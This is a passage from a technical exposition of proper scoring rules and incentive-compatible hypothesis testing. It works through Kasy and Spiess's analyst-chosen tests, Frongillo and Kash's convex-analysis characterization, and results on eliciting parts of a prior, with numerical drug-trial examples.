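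Properization fails when there is no best action. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a penalty equal to the squared forecast error divided by the variance the forecaster reported. She can always lower her expected penalty by reporting a larger variance, unless the variance is capped. A regulator would create the same problem by allowing every test with a size strictly below 0.05. A company could reject on Middle with probability 0.999, but 0.9999 would be better, and no permitted test would be best. Allowing a size of exactly 0.05 as well avoids this.

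### Different signals, same predictive distribution

The only information a scoring rule takes from the forecaster is the reported distribution. Kasy and Spiess's decision rule depends on the signal, and two different signals can lead to the same predictive distribution.

Suppose company A is certain that its drug works and will produce Low, Middle and High with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Company B gives its drug a 0.8 chance of working, and thinks a working drug would produce these outcomes with probabilities 0.025, 0.4875 and 0.4875. Once B allows for the possibility that the drug has no effect, its predictive distribution is also (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

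Neither company may gain by imitating the other. Since they agree about the probability of every outcome, their honest reports must give them the same expected utility. But the reports don't have to lead to the same decisions. The regulator could give the Middle test to A and the High test to B, and each company would expect its test to reject with probability 0.4. If both trials ended in Middle, the regulator would reject the null hypothesis for A but not for B.

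Taken literally, the formula in Proposition 2 excludes this rule. The formula gives the same value of S(π′, π) for any two reported signals with the same predictive distribution, but under this rule a third company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) would expect 0.5 from imitating A and 0.3 from imitating B. The proposition covers such cases if we allow a separate subgradient for each signal instead of one for each distribution. The proof still works because it constructs the subgradient from the decisions that follow each signal.

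This freedom is limited if analysts may hold any belief. Two different planes can touch the surface from below at the same point only where it has a crease, so everywhere else, signals with the same predictive distribution must lead to the same decisions. In the trial, the regulator can treat A and B differently only because both are indifferent between the Middle and High tests.

### Gaps between the possible beliefs

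Gneiting and Raftery's theorem assumes that any mixture of two possible beliefs is also a possible belief. A regulator who knows that there are only two kinds of company has two possible beliefs, and G is defined only at those two. To call G convex, we have to extend it to the beliefs in between.

Frongillo and Kash (2012) show in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that this is always possible. Every report gives the analyst a fixed utility for each outcome, so we can calculate a report's expected utility even under a belief that no analyst holds. The extended G at that belief is the highest expected utility from any permitted report.

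Suppose that the only possible beliefs are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and that honest reports lead to the Middle and High tests, respectively. G is 0.5 at both points. Halfway between them, at (0.25, 0.35, 0.40), the Middle test is worth 0.35 and the High test 0.40, so the extended G is 0.40. A company with this intermediate belief would expect that amount if it chose the better test from the existing menu.

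Frongillo and Kash find that a decision-maker who knows that certain beliefs never occur does not gain any new kind of scoring rule. Every rule that is proper for the smaller set of beliefs extends to one that is proper for all their mixtures. In their example, people's beliefs come only in steps of 0.01, and this restriction leaves the possible scoring rules unchanged. The same holds for a regulator who is sure that every company's predictive distribution is normal. Most mixtures of normal distributions are not normal, but any scoring rule that is proper for the normal distributions still extends to one that is proper for their mixtures.

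Gaps in the set of possible beliefs matter when checking a rule. Frongillo and Kash prove that if the possible beliefs include all their mixtures, checking that nobody gains from a small lie is enough to show that nobody gains from any lie. The example with two kinds of company has no small lies to check, so a rule that gave the Middle and High tests to the wrong companies would pass. Yet each company could raise its power from 0.3 or 0.2 to 0.5 by imitating the other.

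### Properness without strictness

The truthful-message condition allows ties, so it corresponds to properness, not strict properness. Companies with the beliefs (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) both get the Middle test, so neither loses by reporting the other's belief. A strictly proper rule needs a surface with no straight stretches, but the surface for the trial is made entirely of flat pieces.

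Ties like these don't interfere with the regulator's immediate purpose, because whichever of the two beliefs a company reports, she applies the test that is best for it.

Even a rule that ignores the message is proper, because every report has the same expected value. Its planes all coincide, and G is linear. The truthful-message condition therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision-maker learns anything.

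### Limits that forecasters don't face

Proposition 2 covers only the truthful-message condition, but Theorem 1 also requires monotonicity. The naive test from the two-site example ignores the message, so it is a proper scoring rule in the sense just described. But it sometimes rewards an analyst for hiding an estimate, so it is not implementable as it stands. Ordinary scoring rules don't need a condition against hiding because a forecaster can't hide the outcome, such as whether it rained.

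The decision-maker must also choose decisions that exist. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the surface from the proportional rule,

G(P) = p_Low²/18 + p_Middle² + p_High²,

and use Savage's formula to make honesty optimal. For the report (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the formula gives scores of −0.32 for Low, 0.66 for Middle and 0.26 for High. These scores are proper, and the company expects 0.34 from them, as it did before. But the regulator can't reject with probability −0.32.

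A forecaster's employer could put all the scores between 0 and 1 by adding 1 to each and dividing by 2, without changing which report is best. If the regulator did the same, she would reject the null hypothesis for an ineffective drug with probability up to 0.525. For the employer, such changes affect only the wage bill, but for the regulator they change which drugs she approves.

### The same surface in auctions and screening

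Economists used convex functions to describe honest reporting in auctions long before Kasy and Spiess applied them to data analysis. In 1981, Myerson studied sellers who do not know how much potential buyers value an object. For a single buyer, the result is easiest to see with a menu.

Suppose an airline offers a seat for $600, or a half chance of the seat for $250. A passenger who values the seat at t dollars, and may also buy nothing, can expect a gain of

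G(t) = max(0, t/2 − 250, t − 600).

A passenger who values the seat at $650 expects to gain $75 from the half chance and $50 from the certain seat, so they take the half chance. The graph of G has slopes of 0, 1/2 and 1, which are the passenger's chances of getting the seat. Because the slope of a convex curve never falls, passengers who value the seat more never get a smaller chance of it. Myerson showed that a selling procedure makes honesty optimal exactly when these chances never fall as the value rises and the prices follow from G in this way.

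The economist Jean-Charles Rochet extended this result in 1985 to buyers whose preferences take several numbers to describe, with a subgradient in place of the slope. Frongillo and Kash put the results for sellers and forecasters into one theorem. Let t be whatever the person privately knows and t′ what they report. Suppose that, for a fixed report, the expected reward A(t′, t) is a linear function of t plus a constant. Then honesty is optimal if and only if

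A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t − t′)

for some convex function G, where d is the linear function given by a subgradient of G at t′. For a forecaster, t is a distribution, and for a buyer, it is a list of values for the things on sale.

Frongillo and Kash recount that researchers in the two fields had worked largely separately, although several had noticed similarities. In 2013, Amos Fiat and colleagues found a way to turn selling mechanisms into scoring rules, but each rule needed one more outcome than the mechanism had. Others proved Gneiting and Raftery's theorem again at least three times to fit new settings.

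The applications differ in which planes the designer can offer. A seller can raise or lower a plane by changing the price, without affecting the buyer's chance of getting the object, so the seller can choose the chances first and then look for prices that make honesty optimal. Kasy and Spiess's regulator has no price to adjust, because the rejection probabilities determine both the slope and the height of the plane. Shi and colleagues' menus of tests include fees, which give the designer some of the seller's freedom.

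Frongillo and Kash's theorem also applies to authors who care whether a published result is true. Their utility depends on θ as well as on the decision, so two authors with the same predictive distribution may value the same decision rule differently. Expected utility is still linear in the author's joint probabilities for θ and the data, so honesty is still equivalent to the existence of a convex function with the right subgradients, now defined on these joint beliefs. The reward is no longer an ordinary score, since nobody observes θ.

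The general theorem also applies to Savage's problem with the geologist, whose report affects whether the company drills and finds out if there is oil. The geologist's belief is a table giving the probability of each outcome after each possible action. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash worked out the proper scores for this case in 2011, and Frongillo and Kash derive them from the general theorem. The company must divide the part of the payment that depends on the outcome by the probability that it takes the action. If a pessimistic report leads to drilling only 10 percent of the time, this part must be ten times as large as if the company always drilled.

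## Which parts of a prior can be elicited

A proper score gives an analyst a reason to report true beliefs about the outcome of a study, but a decision-maker often wants to know the analyst's beliefs about θ. A regulator, for example, may care more about how sure a company is that its drug works than about how likely it thinks a good trial result is. She can't reward the company for being right about θ, because she never observes it. Her decision depends only on the report and the data, so two companies with the same predictive distribution expect the same reward from any given report, even if their priors differ.

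In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers, Healy and Lambert work out how much of an analyst's prior about θ a decision-maker can learn when she can't check the analyst's study. She asks the analyst to report the prior, collects data she trusts, and pays the analyst according to the report and the data. She knows how the probabilities of the data depend on θ.

### What the data allow

Any piece of information about a prior sorts the possible priors into groups. The mean, for example, groups together priors with equal means. The decision-maker can elicit the information if some scoring rule makes honesty optimal and every report from a different group strictly worse. By Theorem 1 of *Elicitability*, she can do this if and only if priors with the same predictive distribution always fall into the same group.

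One half of the proof is that no payment based on the data can separate priors that predict the same data, as in the example of the two companies. For the other half, the decision-maker needs a score that elicits the whole predictive distribution. The quadratic score does this when there are finitely many outcomes. When there are infinitely many, she lists events whose probabilities together determine the distribution. After the analyst reports, she draws one event from the list at random and pays 1 − (q − x)², where q is the probability that the report implies for the event and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst doesn't know which event she will draw, so a report is optimal only if it implies the analyst's true probability for every event on the list.

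The theorem implies that the decision-maker can elicit the analyst's expectation of a quantity g(θ) if g(θ) has an unbiased estimator, which is a function w of the data whose average equals g(θ), whatever θ is. The analyst's expectation of w is then also their expectation of g(θ), so the decision-maker can ask for a number r and pay 1 − (r − w)², much as Savage elicited the expected profit from an oil well. When the data have finitely many possible values, the expectation can be elicited only if such an estimator exists.

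In the trial with outcomes Low, Middle and High, suppose the regulator knows that a working drug produces Low with probability 0.025, compared with 0.90 for a drug with no effect. Let w be −0.114 after Low and 1.029 after the other two outcomes. Its average is 0 if the drug has no effect and 1 if it works, so it is an unbiased estimator of whether the drug works. A company that gives Low a probability of 0.2 expects w to be

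0.2 × (−0.114) + 0.8 × 1.029 = 0.8,

which is its probability that the drug works. As an estimate from a single trial, w is absurd, because it is always below 0 or above 1. It still gives the company a reason to report 0.8.

This works only because the regulator knows how a working drug behaves. Companies A and B disagreed about that. A was certain that its drug worked, while B gave its own drug a 0.8 chance of working. Both held the predictive distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so no score based on this trial can distinguish them.

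### One patient, two patients, many patients

If θ is the share of patients a drug helps, a trial on one patient elicits only the mean of θ. A trial on two patients also elicits the variance. Two priors from the beta family, which statisticians often use for unknown proportions, illustrate this. Under Beta(1,1), every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating that prior on 9 successes and 9 failures would give Beta(10,10), which is concentrated around 0.5.

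| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(10,10) |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one patient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two successes with two patients | 0.333 | 0.262 |
| One success with two patients | 0.333 | 0.476 |
| No success with two patients | 0.333 | 0.262 |
| Variance of θ | 0.083 | 0.012 |

For a known θ, the probability of two successes is θ², so an analyst who is unsure about θ gives them a probability equal to the mean of θ². Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance of θ, which is 0.333 − 0.25 = 0.083 for the first prior and 0.262 − 0.25 = 0.012 for the second. The decision-maker can therefore elicit the mean and variance by scoring one reported probability against the first patient's result and another against whether both treatments succeed. If the analyst with the Beta(1,1) prior reported 0.262 for two successes, the second score would fall by 0.071², or about 0.005, on average.

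The calculation requires the two results to be independent once θ is known. Under that condition, *Elicitability* proves that if one observation elicits the mean of g₁(θ) and another elicits the mean of g₂(θ), the pair elicits the mean of g₁(θ)g₂(θ). Two observations are also enough to show whether the analyst is certain of θ, provided that different values of θ lead to different probabilities for the data. A company that is certain θ is 0.5 gives two successes a probability of 0.25. If it were unsure of θ but its mean stayed at 0.5, that probability would be higher.

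Researchers in machine learning use the same arithmetic to find out whether a model's uncertainty comes from the data or from the model's own limits. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that looks at X-rays and gives a 50 percent chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One doctor's label for each scan looks the same in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but never about the clear ones.

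*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains models to predict two answers to the same question, with the first answer provided before they predict the second. If a model's predictions already match the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second. In the drug example, the analyst with the Beta(1,1) prior raises the probability of a second success from 0.5 to 0.667 after seeing a first one, while the analyst with the Beta(10,10) prior raises it only to 0.524. Multiplying each increase by the original 0.5 again gives the variance of that analyst's prior.

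Many methods use one answer per question to try to train a model to report its uncertainty about the probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no score can reward this faithfully, because the score would judge a distribution over probabilities by a single outcome. For strictly proper scores, this also follows from Theorem 1. One of their theorems also excludes scores that are proper but not strictly proper, if they are continuous and always favour the report that gave the actual outcome a higher average probability. This theorem is too strong as stated, because with two possible outcomes the squared error of the reported mean is proper and meets both conditions.

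With t patients, the decision-maker can elicit the means of θ, θ², and so on up to θᵗ, which are the first t moments of the prior. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an unbiased estimator for each of them. If X patients recover, the estimate of θᵏ is the number of ways to choose k patients from those X, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all t. For example, if two out of three patients recover, the estimate of θ² is 1/3, because only one of the three possible pairs consists of two patients who recovered.

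Tian and colleagues study large populations, such as a million people each with their own chance of catching flu, and try to recover the distribution of those chances from a few years of records. A set of t yes-or-no results carries no information about a distribution beyond its first t moments, so the limit they find also applies to a single analyst's prior. An analyst who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.211 or 0.789 agrees with the Beta(1,1) analyst about the probability of every possible result with one, two or three patients. They first disagree with four patients, when the first analyst gives four successes a probability of 0.194 and the Beta(1,1) analyst gives 0.200.

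Tian and colleagues note that, for any t, there are two distributions with the same first t moments that lie at least 1/(2t) apart. The distance is how far, on average, one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. With ten patients, two priors that the decision-maker cannot tell apart can therefore differ by 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. This gap shrinks as the number of patients grows, and if the prior has a reasonably smooth density, the decision-maker can elicit an increasingly good approximation to it. *Elicitability* shows that the squared error of this approximation, added up over all values of θ, falls at least as fast as 1/n with n patients.

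### Why the median and the mode are harder

Someone who wants a single best guess about θ might ask for the median or the mode instead of the mean, but no finite number of yes-or-no trials can elicit either if θ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that θ can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that the trial has one patient. The table shows four possible priors.

| Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Mean | Median | Mode |
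|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.36, 0.28, 0.36) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| (0.51, 0.10, 0.39) | 0.464 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.49, 0.14, 0.37) | 0.464 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first two analysts predict the same result but have different modes, and the last two predict the same result but have different medians. In both pairs, moving probability between the middle value and the two outer ones can turn one prior into the other without changing the mean.

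More patients restrict the possible moves, but as long as one move remains, a small version of it can change which value is most likely. *Elicitability* uses this argument to prove that data which elicit the mode must elicit the entire prior, and states that the median behaves similarly. If θ has n possible values, n − 1 trials are enough to elicit the entire prior, so two patients would be enough in this example. If θ can take infinitely many values, no finite number of yes-or-no trials is enough. With infinitely many trials, the decision-maker could work out θ herself.

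### When one observation reveals everything

A single observation can elicit the whole prior if it has enough possible values and the decision-maker knows exactly how its probabilities depend on θ. *Elicitability* gives several examples.

The simplest example comes from the Second World War, when statisticians estimated Germany's tank production from serial numbers. Suppose there are θ tanks, numbered from 1 to θ, and the decision-maker will see one of them, with each equally likely. To elicit the probability that there are at most two tanks, let w be 1 for serial numbers 1 and 2, −2 for serial number 3, and 0 for anything higher. If there are one or two tanks, w is always 1. If there are three or more, serial numbers 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, so w averages 0. The same construction works for any number of tanks, and together these probabilities determine the whole prior.

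Counts that follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of rare events in a fixed period, have the same property. Suppose two analysts each expect one loan default a year on average. The first is certain that the rate θ is 1, and the second thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The first analyst's probability of a year without defaults is 0.37 and the second's is 0.57, so their predictions for one year's count are enough to distinguish them. For a count k with rate θ and any number s, the average of (1 − s)ᵏ is e^(−sθ). An analyst's predictions therefore determine their expectation of e^(−sθ) for every s, and these expectations determine the prior.

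Teicher (1961), in *Identifiability of Mixtures*, used a different argument to prove a result that covers the Poisson case. If a family of distributions has one parameter, and the sum of two independent members is also a member, then a weighted average of the family's distributions determines the weights. Teicher pointed out two years later that this fails in general for binomial distributions, which describe the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, and for normal distributions when both the mean and the variance are unknown.

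Suppose one company is certain that its estimate will be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. Another is certain that the variance is 1 but unsure about the mean, for which it has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Both companies predict a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, so no score can distinguish between them.

*Elicitability* avoids this problem by assuming that every unknown lies within known bounds. This excludes the second company, which gives some probability to arbitrarily large effects. One observation is then enough to elicit the complete prior for a linear model with normal errors. For example, a patient's outcome might depend on age and weight, with unknown coefficients and a normal error of unknown variance. The analyst reports before learning which patient the decision-maker will observe, and so has to be right about patients of every age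 and weight. The result also requires age and weight to vary enough from patient to patient.

The bounds remove the tie between the two companies but barely change the incentives. If the second company cuts its prior off at −4 and 4, the probability it predicts for any event differs from the first company's by less than 0.0001. Under a quadratic score that pays at most a dollar for a single event, it would expect to lose less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar by copying the first company's report. The decision-maker could multiply the payments to make the loss large enough to matter, but a regulator can't multiply probabilities of rejection.

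The result also depends on the errors being exactly normal. If the analyst may hold any belief about the shape of the error distribution, one observation still elicits the means of the coefficients but no longer the complete prior. Four observations are enough to also elicit the variances and covariances of the coefficients, however many characteristics the model includes. All these results assume that the analyst accepts the decision-maker's model of how the data depend on θ. An analyst who privately doubts that model can still report an honest predictive distribution, but using the model to translate her report would give the wrong prior.

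### An honest report can say very little

Theorem 1 describes the most that a decision-maker could learn from the data if she chose her scoring rule for that purpose, but the regulator in the three-outcome trial chooses hers to approve good drugs. If she offers the four corner tests, companies with the beliefs (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) both choose the Middle test. She learns from that choice only that a company considers Middle at least as likely as High and at least one-eighteenth as likely as Low.

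She might want to know more, for instance to plan a later trial. But the Middle test is the only one within the size limit that gives either company its full power. To tell the two companies apart, she has to give at least one of them a different test, which lowers that company's power.

A menu with a curved edge would separate them. Suppose the regulator never rejects on Low, and lets companies choose any rejection probabilities b for Middle and c for High with

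b² + c² ≤ 1/2.

The sum b + c is then at most 1, so the size of the test stays within 0.05. A company maximises p_Middle × b + p_High × c, so it chooses b and c in the same proportion as p_Middle and p_High. The company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) chooses b = 0.606 and c = 0.364, and the one with the belief (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) chooses b = 0.632 and c = 0.316. Their choices reveal the ratios of p_Middle to p_High, which are 5 to 3 and 2 to 1.

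This menu still doesn't reveal how likely a company considers Low. A company with the belief (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) would make the same choice as the first one. To elicit the whole predictive distribution, the regulator could also allow a rejection probability a on Low and require

(18a)² + b² + c² ≤ 1/3,

which again keeps the size within 0.05. The best choice now has 18a, b and c in the same proportion as p_Low/18, p_Middle and p_High, so every belief leads to a different test. The table shows the power that companies expect from each menu.

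| Company's belief (Low, Middle, High) | Corner tests | Curved menu for Middle and High | Curved menu for all three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The last company loses nothing with the first curved menu, because it considers Middle and High equally likely and is happy to split its rejections between them. A company certain of Middle would lose the most, with its power falling from 1 to 0.71.

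The regulator gives up a lot of power for a weak incentive to be honest. Under the first curved menu, the company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) expects power of 0.4123 if it is honest and 0.4111 if it copies the company with the belief (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Its expected power is about 0.09 lower than with the Middle test, but copying the other company would lower it by only another 0.0012.

She can reduce the loss of power by using the curved menu only some of the time. After each company reports its belief, she could hold a lottery that applies the best corner test for that belief with probability 0.9 and the best test from the first curved menu otherwise. Honesty is optimal in both cases, so it is optimal overall. The company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) now expects power of 0.491, close to the original 0.50. But it would lose only 0.00012 by copying the other company's report, because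 the incentive to be honest shrinks in the same proportion as the loss of power.

A decision-maker who could pay money would avoid this trade-off. She could use the corner tests for her decision and add a payment based on a strictly proper score, since an honest report would be best under both the tests and the payment. Without payments, Kasy and Spiess's decision-maker has no reason to replace the corner tests with a curved menu, because she wants high expected power.

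### Data that are good for incentives

Data that are poor for estimating θ can still be good for eliciting someone else's beliefs about it. One tank's serial number gives only a rough idea of how many tanks there are, but it is enough to elicit an analyst's whole prior.

Statisticians usually compare data sources by David Blackwell's order, in which one source is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. Anyone making decisions from data does at least as well with the more informative source. *Elicitability* introduces a second order, in which one source is at least as good as another if it can elicit everything the other can. A source that is more informative in Blackwell's sense is also at least as good for elicitation, but the converse is false.

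For example, suppose a laboratory records a patient's true result 90 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The probability that it records a success is 0.05 + 0.9θ. If θ is near 0.5, a decision-maker needs about 23 percent more patients to estimate it as precisely as she could with clean data. But the noise does no harm when she is eliciting a belief. An analyst whose mean for θ is 0.7 predicts a recorded success with probability 0.68, and the decision-maker can convert this back to 0.7. A laboratory that reversed half of all results at random would be useless for both purposes, because it would record a success half the time whatever θ was.

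The two orders differ only because of noise like the coin tosses. With finitely many outcomes, source A is at least as good as source B for elicitation exactly when A is more informative, in Blackwell's sense, than some noisier version of B. In the noisier version, an outcome drawn uniformly at random sometimes replaces the real one.

Noise does, however, affect the payments a decision-maker needs. A ticket that pays $1 if a treatment succeeds is worth θ dollars on average. To offer the same incentive with the noisy records, she has to pay $1.056 for a recorded success and charge $0.056 for a recorded failure. If she can't charge the analyst, no ticket can offer this incentive. An analyst who is certain that θ is 0 still expects a recorded success 5 percent of the time, so a ticket with no charges is worth nothing to this analyst only if it pays nothing in either case. A regulator who can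 reward the analyst only by rejecting has the same problem, because she can't reject with a probability below 0 or above 1.

Even when payments must lie between 0 and 1, the comparison doesn't always match Blackwell's. Suppose a drug belongs to one of three classes. One test identifies the class half the time and otherwise gives no result. Another always rules out one of the two wrong classes, chosen at random. *Elicitability* shows that the first test can reproduce every incentive the second can create, within the same limits on payments. But the first is not more informative in Blackwell's sense, because someone who has to name a wrong class always succeeds with the second test but, if the classes are equally likely, succeeds only five times out of six with the first.

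Extra data let a decision-maker elicit more features of a prior, but they don't necessarily strengthen the incentive to report honestly. Suppose she elicits the mean of θ from one patient with a score that gives an honest analyst m² on average, where m is the analyst's true mean. An analyst who reports m′ loses (m − m′)² on average. If she observes ten patients and an honest analyst still expects m², the expected loss from reporting m′ is the same, provided that payments vary continuously with the report. The expected-score function for honest analysts determines the expected loss from every misreport, so she can increase that loss only by changing what honest analysts earn.

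## What the equivalence means for using an analyst's prior

A Bayesian regulator would ask a company how likely its drug is to work, update that probability with the trial result, and approve the drug if the updated probability was high enough. If approval is the company's only reward, this rule violates the truthful-message condition.

### A Bayesian rule that rewards exaggeration

Suppose a new drug goes through a trial with three possible outcomes, Low, Middle and High. Everyone agrees that these have probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) if the drug has no effect and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) if it works. Only the company knows q, its own probability that the drug works.

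The regulator asks for q, applies Bayes' rule, and rejects the null hypothesis if the resulting probability that the drug works is at least 0.8. This cut-off suits a regulator who considers approving an ineffective drug four times as bad as turning down a working one. Equivalently, she multiplies the prior odds, q/(1 − q), by the outcome's likelihood ratio (0.22 for Low, 10 for Middle and 6 for High) and rejects if the result is at least 4.

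A company with a q of 0.25 starts with odds of 1/3. Even a Middle outcome raises the odds only to 3.3, a probability of 0.77, so an honest report never leads to approval. The table shows what this company can get by reporting something else.

| Reported q | Outcomes that lead to rejection | Size | Chance of rejection if the true q is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | Middle | 0.05 | 0.163 |
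| 0.50 | Middle, High | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| 0.95 | Low, Middle, High | 1 | 1 |

Every company therefore reports at least 0.95, and the regulator approves every drug whatever its trial shows. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help, because a report close enough to 1 passes any cut-off below 1.

The rule fails because a higher report never leaves the company worse off. Under a proper rule, a false report that does better than the truth at some outcomes must do worse at others that the company considers possible, or it would have the higher expected reward. The corner tests from the earlier trial meet this requirement because a company that switches from the Middle test to the High test gains a rejection on High but loses one on Middle.

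This requirement severely limits how the regulator can use q. A company expects any given test to reject with probability

size + q × (power − size).

As a function of q, this is a straight line that runs from the test's size at q = 0 to its power at q = 1. If less confident companies prefer test A and more confident ones prefer test B, the line for B must start below the line for A and end above it, so B has the smaller size. The companies that doubt their drugs therefore get the test more likely to approve an ineffective drug, the opposite of what the regulator wants. For example, she could offer a 30 percent chance of approval regardless of the result as an alternative to rejecting on Middle and High. Companies with a q below 0.29 would choose the lottery, so she would learn that they had doubts, but only by approving some of their drugs at random.

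The regulator can still use what a company knows about which results its drug would produce if it worked, as she did with the corner tests. In this example everyone agrees about those results, so with a 5 percent limit on size, every company wants the Middle test, however confident it is, and she doesn't need to ask for q.

### Letting the analyst name the test

Kasy and Spiess turn this into a general procedure for a decision-maker who wants the highest expected power among tests of size at most α. According to their Theorem 2, she can do no better than the following procedure.

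Before seeing the data, the analyst names a full-data test t, which gives a probability of rejection for every possible complete set of results. The analyst may choose any such test with a size of at most α. Later the analyst discloses some or all of the results. The decision-maker considers every way of filling in the missing ones and applies the lowest probability of rejection she finds:

b(X_I, I) = min t(X′), taken over all complete data sets X′ that agree with X_I.

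For example, suppose two sites each report a Good or Bad result. If the drug has no effect, each result is Good with probability 0.1, independently of the other. A company names a test that always rejects if both results are Good, rejects with probability 4/9 if only the first is Good, and never rejects otherwise. Its size is 0.01 + 0.09 × 4/9 = 0.05.

If only the first site delivers and its result is Good, the test would reject with probability 1 if the missing result were Good and 4/9 if it were Bad, so the decision-maker rejects with the lower probability, 4/9. If only the second site delivers and its result is Good, she assumes that the first would have been Bad and doesn't reject. The company can't gain by hiding results. If the first site's result is Good and the second's is Bad, the probability of rejection is 4/9 whether the company shows both results or only the Good one.

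The proof has to show that this procedure satisfies the constraints and that no other rule does better. Disclosing another result leaves fewer ways to fill in the missing results, so the minimum can't fall, and b is monotone. The size stays within the limit because b never exceeds the probability that t would have assigned to the complete data. This step assumes that sites don't drop out because their results were going to be bad.

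By naming the right test, the analyst can do at least as well in every case as under any other monotone rule b̃ with a permitted size. Let t be the test that b̃ applies when all the results are available. Because b̃ is monotone, it can't be more likely to reject on a partial disclosure than t is on any complete data set containing it. So b̃'s probability of rejection never exceeds the minimum that the procedure would apply if the analyst named t.

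The analyst and the decision-maker disagree only about size, because the analyst would like to exceed the limit. Once every available test respects the limit, both want the one with the highest expected power for the analyst's belief. The analyst then chooses the test that the decision-maker would choose if she knew the signal, so the truthful-message condition leaves her no worse off. This agreement depends on the decision-maker's aim, and the Bayesian regulator, who wanted a stricter test for doubtful drugs, could not have left the choice to the company.

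### Finding the best test

The analyst still has to work out which test to name, and can do so by linear programming. The unknowns are the probabilities of rejection for all possible disclosures. With two sites, each of which can be Good, Bad or missing, there are nine. The analyst maximises their average, weighted by how likely each case is, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- the full-data test has a size of at most α;
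- every probability lies between 0 and 1;
- no partial disclosure has a higher probability of rejection than a complete data set that contains it.

With ten sites of this kind, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 unknowns, too many to handle by hand. Kasy and Spiess provide an app that solves such problems.

Suppose the company believes the first site will deliver with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, independently. It believes each result will be Good with probability 0.6. The table compares three tests, each of size 0.05.

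| When the test rejects | Power if both deliver | Power if only the first delivers | Power if only the second delivers | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always if both are Good; probability 4/9 if only the first is | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.330 |
| Always if both are Good; probability 2/9 if exactly one is | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.277 |
| Probability 1/2 if the first is Good, whatever the second | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.270 |

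The test with 4/9 solves the linear programme. It equals the test with 2/9 when both sites deliver, but it relies more on the site that is more likely to deliver. An example in Kasy and Spiess's slides has a solution of the same form. When they add a third site that delivers only 10 percent of the time, the best test does not use it.

The decision-maker could in principle solve one large programme herself, covering every signal the analyst might have. She would need to know how likely each signal was and add a truthful-message constraint for every ordered pair of signals. With 100 possible signals, that makes 9,900 constraints. If she lets the analyst choose, the analyst solves a smaller problem using only their own beliefs.

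The problem is even simpler if the analyst knows which statistics will be available. In this case, covered by Proposition 5, the analyst can name a test that uses exactly those statistics and never rejects if one is missing. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the solution is the likelihood-ratio test described earlier.

When availability is uncertain, the best test can have a stranger form, but by Proposition 6 some best test always uses at most one probability of rejection other than 0 and 1, such as the 4/9 above. The proposition also restricts when several data sets may share that probability, and the test with 2/9 violates this restriction. That test chooses with equal probability between the test with 4/9 and its mirror image, which favours the second site, so one of those two is always at least as good.

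Proposition 7 suggests that a reader can learn little about an analyst's prior from the test the analyst chooses. For any test that uses the whole size limit and rejects with probability 0 or 1 for each complete data set, Kasy and Spiess construct a belief that makes the test optimal. They multiply the null probabilities by 2 − α where the test rejects and by 1 − α where it doesn't. For the Middle test and a size limit of 0.05, this gives the belief (0.855, 0.0975, 0.0475). A company with that belief expects to reject less than 10 percent of the time, yet it names the same test as a company that is almost certain of Middle.

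But the constructed belief is about the data, and it may not follow from any prior on θ. Suppose an estimate x is normally distributed around the true effect θ with a standard error of 1, and the null hypothesis is that θ is zero. A test that rejects only when x is within 0.063 of zero has a size of 0.05. For any prior on θ, however, the likelihood ratio is an average of the curves e^(θx − θ²/2), which are convex in x, so a likelihood-ratio test rejects when x is outside some interval. No prior would therefore give an analyst a reason to prefer the test that rejects only near zero, although an analyst certain that θ is zero would be indifferent between it and any other test of the same size. A reader who trusts the model for the data can therefore still learn something from a plan.

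### A plan built from expert forecasts

Kasy and Spiess try out their procedure on an experiment that the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published in 2018. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pressed buttons under 15 incentives and three control conditions. Beforehand, 208 academic experts forecast how well each incentive would work.

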